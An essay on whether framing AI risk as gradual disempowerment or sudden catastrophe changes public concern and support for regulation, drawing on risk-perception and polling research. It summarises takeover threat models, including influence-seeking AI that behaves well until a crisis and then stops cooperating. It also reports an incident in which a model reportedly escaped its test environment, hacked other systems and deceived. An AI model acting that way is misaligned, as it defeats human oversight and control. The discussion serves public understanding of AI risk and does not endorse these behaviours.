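# How framing AI risk as slow erosion or sudden catastrophe affects public support for policy

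## What slow and sudden mean in AI risk, and how framing is tested

The people who explain AI risk to the public, mostly researchers, campaigners, politicians and AI companies, have to choose which features of it to stress. Social scientists call this choice framing, and it can change how people judge an issue. Sudden-catastrophe framing presents AI risk as an abrupt event with very large losses, such as AI systems slipping out of human control and killing a great many people. Slow-erosion framing presents it as harm that builds up through many small steps, as work disappears, institutions weaken and people have less and less say over how their societies run. The two framings may differ in how much they worry people, which policies they lead people to support, and how long that support lasts.

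The same technical fault can be described as a slow or a sudden disaster. *What failure looks like* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, gives two accounts of alignment risk, the risk that capable AI systems pursue goals their makers and users did not intend. In the slow version, which he calls "going out with a whimper", machine learning gets very good at goals that are easy to measure, such as lowering the number of reported crimes, and much less good at goals that are hard to measure, such as preventing crime. Companies, police forces and legislatures hand more and more decisions to such systems. The measured results improve and people grow richer for a while, but human reasoning gradually loses its influence over where society is going, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. In the sudden version, "going out with a bang", training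 has also produced systems that seek influence and behave well as long as doing so earns them more of it. Then a war or a serious cyberattack strikes, some automated systems fail, the failures spread, and the influence-seeking systems stop cooperating.

Carl Shulman, another researcher, complained in the comments that the phrasing misled people about how bad the end state was. He pointed to a Vox article that summarized the slow version as humans becoming irrelevant but not extinct, and that seemed to assume no robot army ever took over. Christiano agreed that there had been a miscommunication. He also granted that the slow phase might look brief to an onlooker, lasting perhaps a year or so before an outright takeover. Readers seem to have assumed that a slower process meant a milder outcome, which Christiano had not intended.

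### Decisive and accumulative risk

Philosophers have since defined the two stories more exactly. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two causal routes to such an outcome. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event causes it, typically the arrival of a superintelligent system with the wrong goals. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions accumulate and weaken society's capacity to recover, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

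A decisive catastrophe starts with one AI system, whose effects spread to nearly every part of a connected world. Nothing counteracts its growth, because each resource the system gains helps it gain the next. An accumulative catastrophe starts with many AI systems that disrupt different clusters of institutions, and those disruptions then make one another worse. Kasirzadeh compares this process to greenhouse gas emissions, which are trivial individually but may together do irreversible harm.

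Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has eroded trust in governments. An AI-driven cyberattack then takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, states that no longer trust one another cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. People living through the last weeks of this scenario would call it sudden, even though the weakening beforehand was slow. Calling a risk "gradual" therefore leaves open whether it would also end gradually.

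Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that became global. The pandemic shows how far a shock can spread, but it is much weaker evidence that recovery would fail, since most economies did recover.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

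A second gradual account needs no final trigger. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) asks why economies, states and cultures serve people even as well as they do. One reason is that people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other, which the paper considers more important, is that these systems need people. Wages have made up around 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%, so an economy that ignored what people want would have no workers or customers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictatorship needs human police, who can refuse orders.

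Gradual disempowerment is the loss of this influence as AI replaces people step by step. The nearest existing parallel is the rentier state, a country whose government lives on oil or similar revenue. Because it depends less on taxing its citizens, it has less reason to listen to them. If AI systems did most of the work and most of the policing, and taxes on AI profits paid for the government, many more states would be in that position. This could happen without any AI system rebelling, if each firm or ministry chose AI because it was cheaper and better, under pressure from competitors that had already done so. Obvious remedies can shift the problem elsewhere. If the state pays an income to everyone who has lost a job, for example, citizens come to depend on a government that no longer needs their work or taxes.

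Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps richer than today, but lose influence over important decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food, land or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues consider a permanent loss of influence an existential catastrophe in itself, and they think extinction could plausibly follow, since neither the economy nor the state would still depend on keeping people alive.

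That claim depends mostly on permanence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a scale of effective human agency from 0 to 1. A low score is existential only if people have also permanently lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. A country where software drafts most of the laws has not reached that point if its citizens can take the job back. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people can lose some control to AI far below superintelligence, and that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. By these definitions, slow erosion can end as badly as a sudden catastrophe, but much of what people call erosion would never end that badly.

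Expert bodies include the slow route in their accounts of AI risk without treating it as established. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines loss of control to include people passively ceding control as well as AI systems actively undermining it, and lists gradual, systemic change as one possible path. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence written for policymakers, also distinguishes active from passive loss of control. It calls the idea that individual losses of autonomy could add up across society and cross some threshold "highly speculative". It is hardly firmer about active loss of control, which some experts consider likely enough to deserve attention and others consider implausible. A communicator who switches from the sudden story to the slow one is therefore still describing a speculative risk.

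In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička objects that the feedback loops in the gradual scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues only make matters worse, while the public looks on. He argues that history suggests people do not always look on, citing the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He concedes that the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer the objection, since they expect AI-assisted security forces to make protest harder and companies that profit from automation to influence politics and culture. These riots cannot settle who is right, but if Jedlička is even partly right, accounts of gradual risk need to include public opinion, because erosion that people notice and resist may stop.

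### Five features that messages change together

"Slow" and "sudden" describe only one property of a harm, and real messages rarely change one property at a time. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sorts risks along separate dimensions, such as whether anyone intended the harm and whether one AI system or many take part. Messages about risk benefit from similar treatment. At least five features matter:

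- **Speed:** how fast the harm unfolds once it has begun.
- **How soon it comes:** whether it is happening now, next year or in several decades.
- **Severity:** how much people lose, and whether they can recover it.
- **Concreteness:** whether the message gives a particular event, place or victim.
- **Whom it hurts:** the listener, the listener's children, some other group, or everyone.

Four examples show how differently these can combine.

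| Example | Speed | How soon | Severity | Concreteness | Whom it hurts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI-designed virus escapes from a laboratory next year | Sudden | Soon | Perhaps thousands of deaths; society recovers | High | People nearby, then possibly anyone |
| AI systems seize power in 2050 | Sudden | Distant | Existential | Low, unless the message tells a detailed story | Everyone |
| Employers replace workers with AI now | Gradual overall, abrupt for each worker | Present | Serious, usually recoverable | High | Workers in particular jobs |
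| Voters and parliaments lose their hold on decisions | Gradual | Partly present, the worst of it distant | Existential if permanent | Low | All citizens, none in particular |

If a campaign tested the takeover message against the job-loss message and the job-loss message won, the result wouldn't show that people respond better to slow harm. The messages differ in all five respects, and the job-loss message may have won because it describes something already happening to people the listener knows. The same caution applies to any contrast between extinction and everyday harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws such a contrast in arguing for messages about harms like lost jobs.

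The most common confusion is between slow harm and present harm. Present-harm framing describes harms that people can already see, and many of these happen quickly. The *Singapore Consensus* cites a Unicef finding that 1.2 million children in 11 countries reported, within one year, that someone had turned images of them into sexually explicit fakes. This can happen to a child overnight. The loss of democratic control in the table's last row is slow, and most of it has yet to happen. Evidence that people care about fake images of children is therefore not evidence that they will care about a gradual loss of political influence.

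A risk can also be described concretely without being near in time. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a study in which the most compelling story was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. That story was hypothetical and set in the future, while the others came from real news reports. A distant danger can evidently feel vivid when the story is about a particular person, though the victim may not be what made the difference here, because a nerve agent is frightening in itself.

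### Concern, salience, support and action

Whether a message works also depends on what it is meant to achieve. Concern is how worried a person says they are. Salience is how important they consider the issue compared with others, which a pollster might measure by asking them to name the country's most important problem. Someone who is very worried about AI might still name the cost of living. Policy support is the share of people who say they favour a given measure, such as compulsory safety tests. Mobilisation is action beyond stating an opinion, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

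The evidence gives reason to doubt that each of these leads to the next. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarises focus groups that the research firm Engagious held with American conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026. In the first round, participants supported six interventions, including government testing and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Support also depended on how the question described the policy, with conservatives more receptive to specific measures than to the idea of "more regulation".

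Moving people from opinion to action is harder still. Drawing on research into social movements, Jedlička notes that attitudes alone rarely lead to collective action. People also need a shared identity and a goal, organisations with resources, and a political opening. A message may raise agreement by ten points and produce no calls to Congress, because agreeing takes no effort and nobody has told the listener whom to call.

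### How researchers test a message

The best way to test whether a message changes opinions is a survey experiment. Researchers randomly assign people to read different messages, or none, and then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any difference in their answers beyond what chance would produce is an effect of the message. If about half the respondents favour a policy, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is roughly six percentage points with 500 people in each group, and about two with 5,000. A small study that finds "no difference" between slow and sudden messages may therefore have been too small to detect one.

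Randomisation alone does not separate the effects of the five features. If one group reads about a takeover and the other about job losses, the experiment shows only which whole message had more effect. To isolate speed, researchers would need versions that differ only in speed. They could write four texts, describing a sudden harm now, a sudden harm in twenty years, a slow harm now and a slow harm in twenty years, with the same losses and the same victims in each. Comparing the sudden texts with the slow ones, averaged over the two dates, would then give the effect of speed. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi used survey experiments to study a different question, whether stories of existential risk distract people from AI's present harms.

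Even a large and careful survey experiment usually has people read a text once and answer questions a few minutes later. Respondents read the text because it is part of the survey, and they see no opposing argument. To learn whether an effect lasts a month, researchers must survey the same people again.

A best-and-worst choice test, which market researchers call MaxDiff, ranks messages by how convincing people find them. Respondents see several sets of a few messages and pick the most and least convincing in each. Analysts use these choices to place all the messages on one scale. In the usual model, each message has a score *u*, and the chance that someone picks it as best is *e* to the power *u*, divided by the sum of that quantity over every message on the screen. If one message scores 0.7 higher than another, people pick it as best about twice as often. The method can rank dozens of messages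 cheaply, and because respondents have to choose, they cannot rate everything as "very convincing". But the scale is relative, so a weak message can rank first if the others are weaker. The messages people find convincing may also differ from those that would change their minds, and the test cannot measure persuasion without a comparison group that saw no message.

In a dial-test focus group, a few participants turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, and a moderator then asks about their reactions. The dial readings can show at which sentence the group lost interest or stopped believing the speaker, and the discussion can suggest why. The group is too small to represent the public, and participants influence one another during the discussion.

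The Engagious groups show both the value and the limits of the method. In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, and conservatives found the case for catastrophic risk unconvincing. For the second round, the firm replaced those warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Engagious reports that the change had a sizable persuasive effect, and it may well have. But the firm also acknowledged in the second script that the danger sounded like science fiction, and replaced a weak argument about AI making people dumber with one about dehumanisation. The incident was recent, real, sudden and easy to picture, so even if it persuaded people, the groups cannot show which of those qualities mattered.

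## The case that sudden catastrophe moves people most

The main support for sudden-catastrophe framing comes from psychologists' research on people's fear of sudden disasters, which began decades before anyone tested messages about AI. A plane crash that kills 200 people leads the news for days, and governments investigate it and change the rules, but the same number of road deaths spread over a few days brings no such response. If people respond to AI in the same way, a campaign for strict AI laws should talk about AI systems killing a great many people at once, because a story of slow decline won't move people, however badly it ends.

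### Dread and the demand for regulation

Paul Slovic set out the best-known version of this research in *Perception of risk* (1987). In his method, the psychometric approach, people rate many hazards on many scales, and researchers look for patterns in the ratings. In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe a study in which 95 Americans judged 30 activities and technologies, from nuclear power to bicycles. The participants were students, members of a business club, or members of the League of Women Voters and their spouses. Each person gave a score of 10 to the hazard that seemed least risky and scored the others relative to it. They also rated every hazard on nine seven-point scales, such as how voluntary the exposure is, how well science understands the risk and how much dread it arouses. Finally, they judged whether the present level of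 risk was acceptable or called for serious action, such as legislation.

Many of these ratings are correlated. When people consider a hazard voluntary, for example, they also tend to consider it controllable and well known. Factor analysis, a statistical method that condenses overlapping ratings into a few dimensions, repeatedly produced two main ones. The dread factor reflects how catastrophic, deadly and frightening a hazard seems, and the unknown factor reflects how poorly understood it seems. "Dread risk" usually means a hazard that scores high on the dread factor, typically one that could kill many people at once.

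The higher a hazard scored on the dread factor, the riskier laypeople considered it, the more they wanted the risk reduced and the stricter the regulation they wanted. Experts ranked the 30 hazards in line with annual deaths, with motor vehicles first and nuclear power 20th, whereas the students and the League members both ranked nuclear power first. Laypeople who were asked to estimate annual deaths came fairly close to the technical estimates, so they knew roughly how many people each hazard killed but meant something more by "risk" than deaths per year.

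The individual correlations support the catastrophe message less strongly than the evidence so far. Across the 30 hazards, perceived risk correlated at 0.68 with dread and 0.71 with the chance that an accident would be fatal, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. It correlated at only 0.30 with catastrophic potential, the scale closest to "many deaths at once". The League members ranked handguns, smoking and motorcycles near the top, although these kill people one or a few at a time.

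These correlations also compare hazards, using ratings averaged over everyone. When Slovic and colleagues compared individuals' ratings of the same hazard, the average correlation between dread and perceived risk fell to 0.19. Careless answers explain part of the drop. Agreement explains some of it too, because if everyone gives nuclear power the highest rating on a scale, there is no variation between people to correlate. Still, the lower figure is more relevant to campaigners, who want to change how individuals feel about a single hazard.

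Death tolls mattered less than what an accident revealed about a technology's dangers. In one study, 21 women rated ten imaginary accidents. The number of deaths predicted how much grief they thought an accident would cause, but not how worried they would be or how much effort they wanted society to put into preventing another. Those two ratings depended on whether the accident suggested that a technology was more dangerous than people had thought. A bus that skids on ice and kills 27 people reveals little about buses, while a partial reactor meltdown that kills one worker may reveal a lot about reactors. Slovic and colleagues point to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which caused no immediate deaths but transformed the American nuclear industry. In a second study, 78 students rated how far an accident with one or two deaths would serve as a warning of worse to come. Their ratings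 were highest for hazards that were both dreaded and poorly understood.

### Where AI would fall on the map

Nuclear reactors, radioactive waste and DNA technology fell in the region of high dread and poor understanding, while cars, bicycles and power mowers fell in the opposite corner. A sudden AI catastrophe would probably fall near nuclear reactors because it would be deadly and involuntary, and ordinary people could do little to control it. It would also be poorly understood, since even the developers of advanced AI systems understand them only in part.

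Job loss from AI would probably score much lower on the dread factor. It rarely kills anyone, people have lived with unemployment for generations, and a worker can at least try to retrain or move. It might score fairly high on the unknown factor, since nobody can confidently predict which jobs will go. If so, the model predicts that people will want regulation more strongly when they think about catastrophe than when they think about job loss.

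There are two reasons to be careful with that prediction. The original list contained no economic harms, and the question about acceptable risk concerned the risk of death, so job loss may look mild on this map only because the scales weren't designed to measure economic harm. The model also doesn't account for doubt about whether a hazard exists, whereas everyone who rated nuclear power knew that reactors existed. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, avoided this problem by asking 400 American voters and 120 AI experts to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 AI risks separately. Both groups considered existential risks such as the collapse of civilisation more damaging than economic or ethical ones, but much less likely. The perceived severity of a catastrophe therefore helps a message about it,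 but the message also has to overcome the belief that the catastrophe is unlikely.

The finding about warnings suggests that it might not take a large disaster to alarm people about AI. Even an incident that killed no one, such as the Hugging Face one, could persuade them that AI companies had lost control of their systems.

### What people do after a sudden disaster

Rating a risk on a form takes little effort, so evidence from behaviour carries more weight. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, Gigerenzer (2006) examined how Americans travelled after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Air travel was 20% lower in October 2001 than a year earlier, and still 12% lower in December. Traffic on rural interstate highways, which carry much of the country's long-distance driving, had been about 1% above the previous year's level before the attacks and was 5.2% above it in the last three months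 of 2001.

Gigerenzer then compared fatal crashes with the average for 1996 to 2000, adjusted for a slight rise in early 2001. The twelve months from October 2001 had 1,505 more fatal crashes than expected. At 1.06 deaths per crash, that is an estimated 1,595 extra deaths, about six times the 256 passengers who died on the four hijacked planes.

Su and colleagues disputed this in 2009, as *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) recounts. They argued that American driving normally grew by about 2.9% a year, so the increase after the attacks was ordinary. They found a significant rise in road deaths only in the Northeast, and suggested that stress had made people there drive worse. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 with data for each state. Monthly driving per person had risen by 27.2 miles after the attacks, compared with 9.9 in the same months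 of earlier years. The increase was greatest where people had the most highways and cars, and deaths rose where driving rose. That is a good answer to the stress theory, but the figure of 1,595 extra deaths is still an estimate from a single event with no control group.

Attacks in Europe had different side effects. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, Spaniards travelled less by train for two months but did not drive more. After the London bombings of July 2005, Ayton and colleagues found 7.1% fewer Underground journeys than expected and 10.6% more cycling. London's cyclists suffered 214 more casualties than expected in the second half of that year. In all three countries, people avoided the kind of transport terrorists had attacked, and what they did instead depended on the alternatives available.

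The American government reacted too, dramatically increasing its spending on homeland security after 2001, according to *Scales of risk and adaptive 'dread'*, a 2025 paper on the evolution of such fears. The paper argues that this came at the expense of other needs, such as education and health care. By contrast, fear of particulate air pollution stays low relative to the danger because the pollution is chronic and few people are aware of it, according to *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, a Nieman Reports list that Slovic reviewed.

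This evidence supports the claim that a sudden disaster can change behaviour and budgets, but it is less direct evidence that warning people of a future disaster can do the same. Americans in late 2001 had watched the attacks on television, whereas people warned about an AI catastrophe have only the speaker's word that it could happen.

### Whether the stronger fear is a mistake

Gigerenzer notes that driving twelve miles carries about the same risk of death as a nonstop flight, so Americans who drove across several states instead of flying, in order to stay safe, were taking the greater risk. Their fear misled them as travellers, but the same fear might still be reasonable for a society deciding which dangers to prevent.

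Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013), in *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, use simulations to argue that a sudden disaster does more harm to a population than a slow one, even when both kill the same number of people. The simplest simulation has a population of 40, with four generations of ten, in which each young adult has one child per time step. A disaster that kills five young adults at once reduces the population to 35, and then to 30 at the next step, because the victims' children are never born. A disease that kills one young adult per step for five steps also reduces the population to 30, but only at the sixth step. Over the first five steps, the population hit by the sudden disaster is smaller by 4, 7, 5, 3 and 1 people, for a total of 20.

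More realistic versions gave similar results. In one, based on the American population of 2010, a disaster killed a fifth of an age group either at once or over ten years. The sudden version led to more lost years of life in total, especially when it killed children or young adults. In a small population of 160, the difference shrank, and sometimes reversed, when the victims were old.

Much of this result comes from timing. The sudden disaster always strikes at the start of the ten years over which the slow one kills people, so its victims die several years earlier on average. If it were equally likely to strike at any point in that period, the expected losses from the two disasters would be roughly equal. The simulations also don't explain why people fear sudden loss, since Bodemer and colleagues didn't survey anyone.

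A stronger reason to fear sudden losses is that they leave less time to respond. A country that loses people gradually can investigate the cause and change course if it notices the losses, but a large enough disaster removes the chance to learn from it. This is most true of extinction, since nobody would be left to recover. Still, the fear is reasonable only in proportion to how likely the disaster is, and dread is not a reliable guide to likelihood.

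People may not even weigh deaths more heavily when they occur together. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, reviewed studies in which people chose, as a policymaker would, between risks to other people's lives, usually with the same expected number of deaths for each option. People averse to catastrophe would prefer to spread the deaths out, but only three of the 19 results showed this preference. Thirteen showed the opposite, and three were mixed. In one study of 222 people, 20% thought 25 to 30 deaths in a single London Underground accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. Participants in another study blamed planners for repeated small accidents but saw a rare large one as bad luck, which may be one reason for this pattern.

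These were hypothetical choices, and most involved fewer than a thousand deaths. The wording of the question also mattered a great deal. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem about a disease threatening 600 people, 78% gambled when the options described deaths, and 72% chose the certain outcome when the same options described lives saved. One of the three exceptions, which concerned nuclear accidents, is encouraging for the catastrophe message. Rheinberger and Treich find this exception unsurprising because nuclear accidents are rare and beyond individual control, whereas road accidents are common and drivers have some control over them. Dread may therefore depend more on the technology than on the size of the death toll. If so, advocates who want to use dread would have to convince people that AI resembles nuclear power, and citing more victims would not achieve that.

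A higher death toll may add little to people's fear. *The Risks We Dread* (Galesic and Garcia-Retamero, 2012) reports nine experiments in which people said how afraid they would be of a disease, a factory accident or an earthquake that threatened to kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people, usually in their own town. Fear rose between 10 and 100 deaths and then levelled off. Galesic and Garcia-Retamero suggest that a person knows only about 100 people well, so further deaths add little to the personal threat. Some of the experiments were very small, with 30 participants split among three groups, but the pattern recurred in larger ones. People were clearly more upset at the thought of losing 1,000 euros than 100, so they were not insensitive to numbers in general.

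A similar pattern seems to hold for the largest catastrophes. The Psychologist reports a study of 1,251 Britons that included a comparison between no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked extinction as the worst outcome, but fewer than a quarter thought the step from 80% to 100% was worse than the step from nothing to 80%. Many advocates think the last step matters most because it also prevents all future generations from existing. Warnings that treat extinction as uniquely bad therefore rely on a concern that most listeners do not feel without prompting.

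### Extinction as the message

Advocates for AI safety have nevertheless put extinction at the centre of their best-known appeals. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading researchers and the heads of several AI companies signed it. The comparison drew on two dangers that people already feared and governments already took seriously.

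Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement in its 2023 survey and 26% disagreed. In a follow-up survey, 31% disagreed. The research group asked people in that survey to explain their answers, then sorted the reasons given by those who disagreed into categories. One answer could fall into several categories.

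| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Many of those in the first group objected specifically to the comparison with nuclear war or pandemics. They may have favoured action on AI but thought that the comparison, which made the warning sound serious to other people, exaggerated the risk.

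Agreement with the statement is also weak evidence of how much people were thinking about the danger. When Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 Americans in April 2023, a few weeks before the statement appeared, 72% said that in their daily lives they worried about AI only a little or not at all. Asked for the most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. Even so, 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, so majority support for regulation evidently did not require widespread worry.

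Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) dropped the diplomatic comparison in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Soares explains why they speak so plainly in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. His reasons have more to do with being believed than with frightening people. He argues that listeners pick up social cues, so a speaker who seems ashamed of the idea teaches them to treat it as shameful. He also sees no need to present it as a fringe view when Nobel laureates and the heads of AI laboratories share the concern.

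Soares argues that a mild request undermines an extreme warning. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports, but which the governor vetoed. Soares had advised its drafters to be explicit about extinction and to ask for stronger measures. Politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance later described AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry. Soares thinks the timid message invited this, because people who really believed that everyone was going to die would not ask for annual paperwork. A friend of his who had helped write the bill concluded instead that a slightly weaker version might have become law. Soares admits that each of them could interpret the veto to fit what they already believed.

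Soares offers the reception of the book as better evidence. Of seven national security professionals whom he and Yudkowsky approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. He also describes a dinner where others raised only modest worries and an elected official replied with a fear that superintelligence would wipe out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. Soares acknowledges that these responses are filtered, since most politicians and most people working in AI declined to comment. The anecdotes show that a speaker can give blunt warnings without losing the respect of serious people, but not how the public responds, because nobody gave a comparable audience a milder book.

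Public attention, meanwhile, was hard to hold. In March 2026, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, described talk of extinction as something most people had left behind once they began using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. This was an impression, not a measured result, and it came before that summer's polls.

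### A danger nobody has seen

People could picture the hazards in Slovic's studies because they had seen photographs of mushroom clouds and read about plane crashes. Nobody has seen an AI system kill the population of a city, let alone a species, and many people picture a film instead. Someone who treats the warning as fiction will feel no dread, however frightening the scenario it describes.

DNA technology is a partial counterexample to this objection. It had caused no known catastrophe when people rated it, yet it ranked among the most dreaded and least understood hazards, so people can dread a hazard that has no precedent. But people already knew what an epidemic was, so they could imagine an engineered germ without much help. An AI takeover resembles nothing that familiar, except perhaps war.

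In the 2023 survey, only 2.9% of those who disagreed with the extinction statement mentioned science fiction. About 7% of the whole follow-up sample flatly denied that AI would cause extinction, and nearly as many thought the danger too remote to matter yet. Several said that a programmed machine must do as its programmers wish, or that someone could simply switch it off. These objections are about how AI could cause extinction, so describing the deaths more vividly does not answer them.

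In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll, people who expected AI to do more harm than good were more likely to worry about it, and this link was stronger than the one between worry and expecting extinction. The researchers suggest this is because harms such as job loss are easier to imagine than extinction. They also say that the question about overall harm may capture every kind of concern, including extinction.

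Advocates could respond by warning of a smaller disaster. A virus designed with AI, or an attack that shuts down hospitals and power stations, would be sudden and deadly, and people already know what epidemics and blackouts are like. If Galesic and Garcia-Retamero are right, a few hundred deaths in the listener's own town may frighten people as much as thousands would. However, people would then want protection from that particular disaster. Screening synthetic DNA orders and hardening the power grid are sensible, but neither would stop a company from building an AI system it could not control.

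## Why gradual harm often goes unnoticed

People who favour warning about sudden catastrophe argue that slow harm rarely moves anyone, because at every stage the situation looks much as it did shortly before. Suppose a welfare office lets software decide a few more claims each year. No one there ever decides to hand the welfare system over to AI, so opponents have no such decision to oppose.

Three mechanisms could explain why gradual harm often goes unnoticed. People may judge the present against the recent past, so their idea of normal shifts as conditions change. They may react mainly to clear events, such as a broken law or a closed office, and a series of small steps may never produce one. The benefits of a change may also arrive before its harms, which gives people a reason to welcome it while it is still easy to reverse. The evidence for these mechanisms comes mostly from research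 on climate and politics, and some of it has not held up.

### How the idea of normal moves

The best measurement of a moving reference point comes from research on weather. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) studied how long people go on remarking on unusual temperatures. From 2.18 billion posts by Twitter users in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, they counted how many in each county and week contained words about the weather. They then compared each week's temperature with the 1980s average for the same county and time of year. Because some counties had warmed or cooled more than others since then, the researchers could compare counties where an unusual temperature was new with counties that had experienced it for years.

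People posted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and season, but the effect faded as that weather recurred. In the coldest quarter of the data, a temperature three degrees Celsius below the old average led to extra posts at first, but to no extra posts after about five years of repetition. The effect faded even faster in hot and humid weeks, although that estimate is less precise. People seemed to judge what was normal by the weather they had experienced two to eight years earlier, especially two to four years earlier.

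A baseline that moves in this way can hide a very large change. In the model that Moore and colleagues fitted, normal is a weighted average of the temperatures from two to eight years ago. If the temperature rises by the same amount every year, the gap between the current year and normal stays constant, and equals the annual rise multiplied by the weighted average lag in years. With an illustrative rise of 0.05 degrees a year and a lag of four years, each year feels 0.2 degrees too warm, even though fifty years of warming add up to 2.5 degrees. When Moore and colleagues applied their own weights to climate projections with high emissions, temperatures stayed only slightly above the moving baseline throughout this century. On average, 26% of years were cooler than people would have expected.

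People might stop remarking on the weather because they have adapted to it, for example by buying air conditioners. To test this, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Unusual cold and humid heat made these posts more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure. People had stopped talking about conditions that still made them feel worse, which the researchers call a "boiling frog" effect, after the apocryphal story of a frog that sits still in slowly heated water.

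However, people who stop complaining about the heat on Twitter can still vote for a carbon tax, and Moore and colleagues say the link between their measure and support for climate policy is not straightforward. In a simple first analysis, they found that belief in climate change across counties was related to temperatures measured against the moving baseline, even after they allowed for total warming since the 1980s. They also expect people to get used to storms, floods and wildfires less readily than to changes in average temperature.

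The formula also gives a reason to doubt that the same thing would happen with AI. The gap between the present and what people consider normal grows with the speed of the change, so a reference point that lags by several years hides a fifty-year change much better than a five-year one. If AI took over most office work within five years, the change would be gradual compared with a military takeover, but people would still be comparing their workplaces with the ones they had known before.

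### Many small steps or one large one

The most direct test of whether people overlook small steps no longer counts as good evidence. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) showed 76 people pictures of jars that each held about $10 in pennies and asked them to approve or reject an estimate of each jar's value. Participants earned more by approving high estimates, but risked a $5 penalty if a random check found that an approved estimate was off by more than 10%. For one group, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. For the other, they stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. Over the last six rounds, when both groups saw the same inflated estimates, the first group approved 52% of them and the second 24%. In a second study, with 74 people, the groups' reported approval rates were 43% and 12% over the two rounds after the jump.

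Bazerman withdrew his support for these findings in February 2025 on Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers who published with Francesca Gino report where the data in their joint papers came from. He wrote that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper and that it had not confirmed the original result. According to his entries on the site, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four of the paper's studies, and he never had access to the raw data. The difference between 52% and 24% is therefore no longer reliable evidence that people overlook gradual wrongdoing.

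Research on people's own misconduct is also inconclusive. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes four experiments by David Welsh and colleagues, in which getting away with small misdeeds made it easier for people to justify larger ones. But in four other experiments, reported in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, participants were more likely to commit severe corruption when the opportunity came abruptly than when they had first engaged in minor forms of it. Someone who slides into cheating is also in a different position from a citizen who watches an institution decline, and the citizen's reaction matters for AI policy.

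A study of democratic backsliding, the step-by-step weakening of democracy by elected leaders, comes closer to that situation. In *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, Yeung (2025) asked 4,234 Americans to imagine a governor of their state who agreed with them on four policy issues and, unless they were Independents, belonged to their party. The governor took six actions, three months apart. After each one, respondents said whether they would vote to remove the governor in a recall election.

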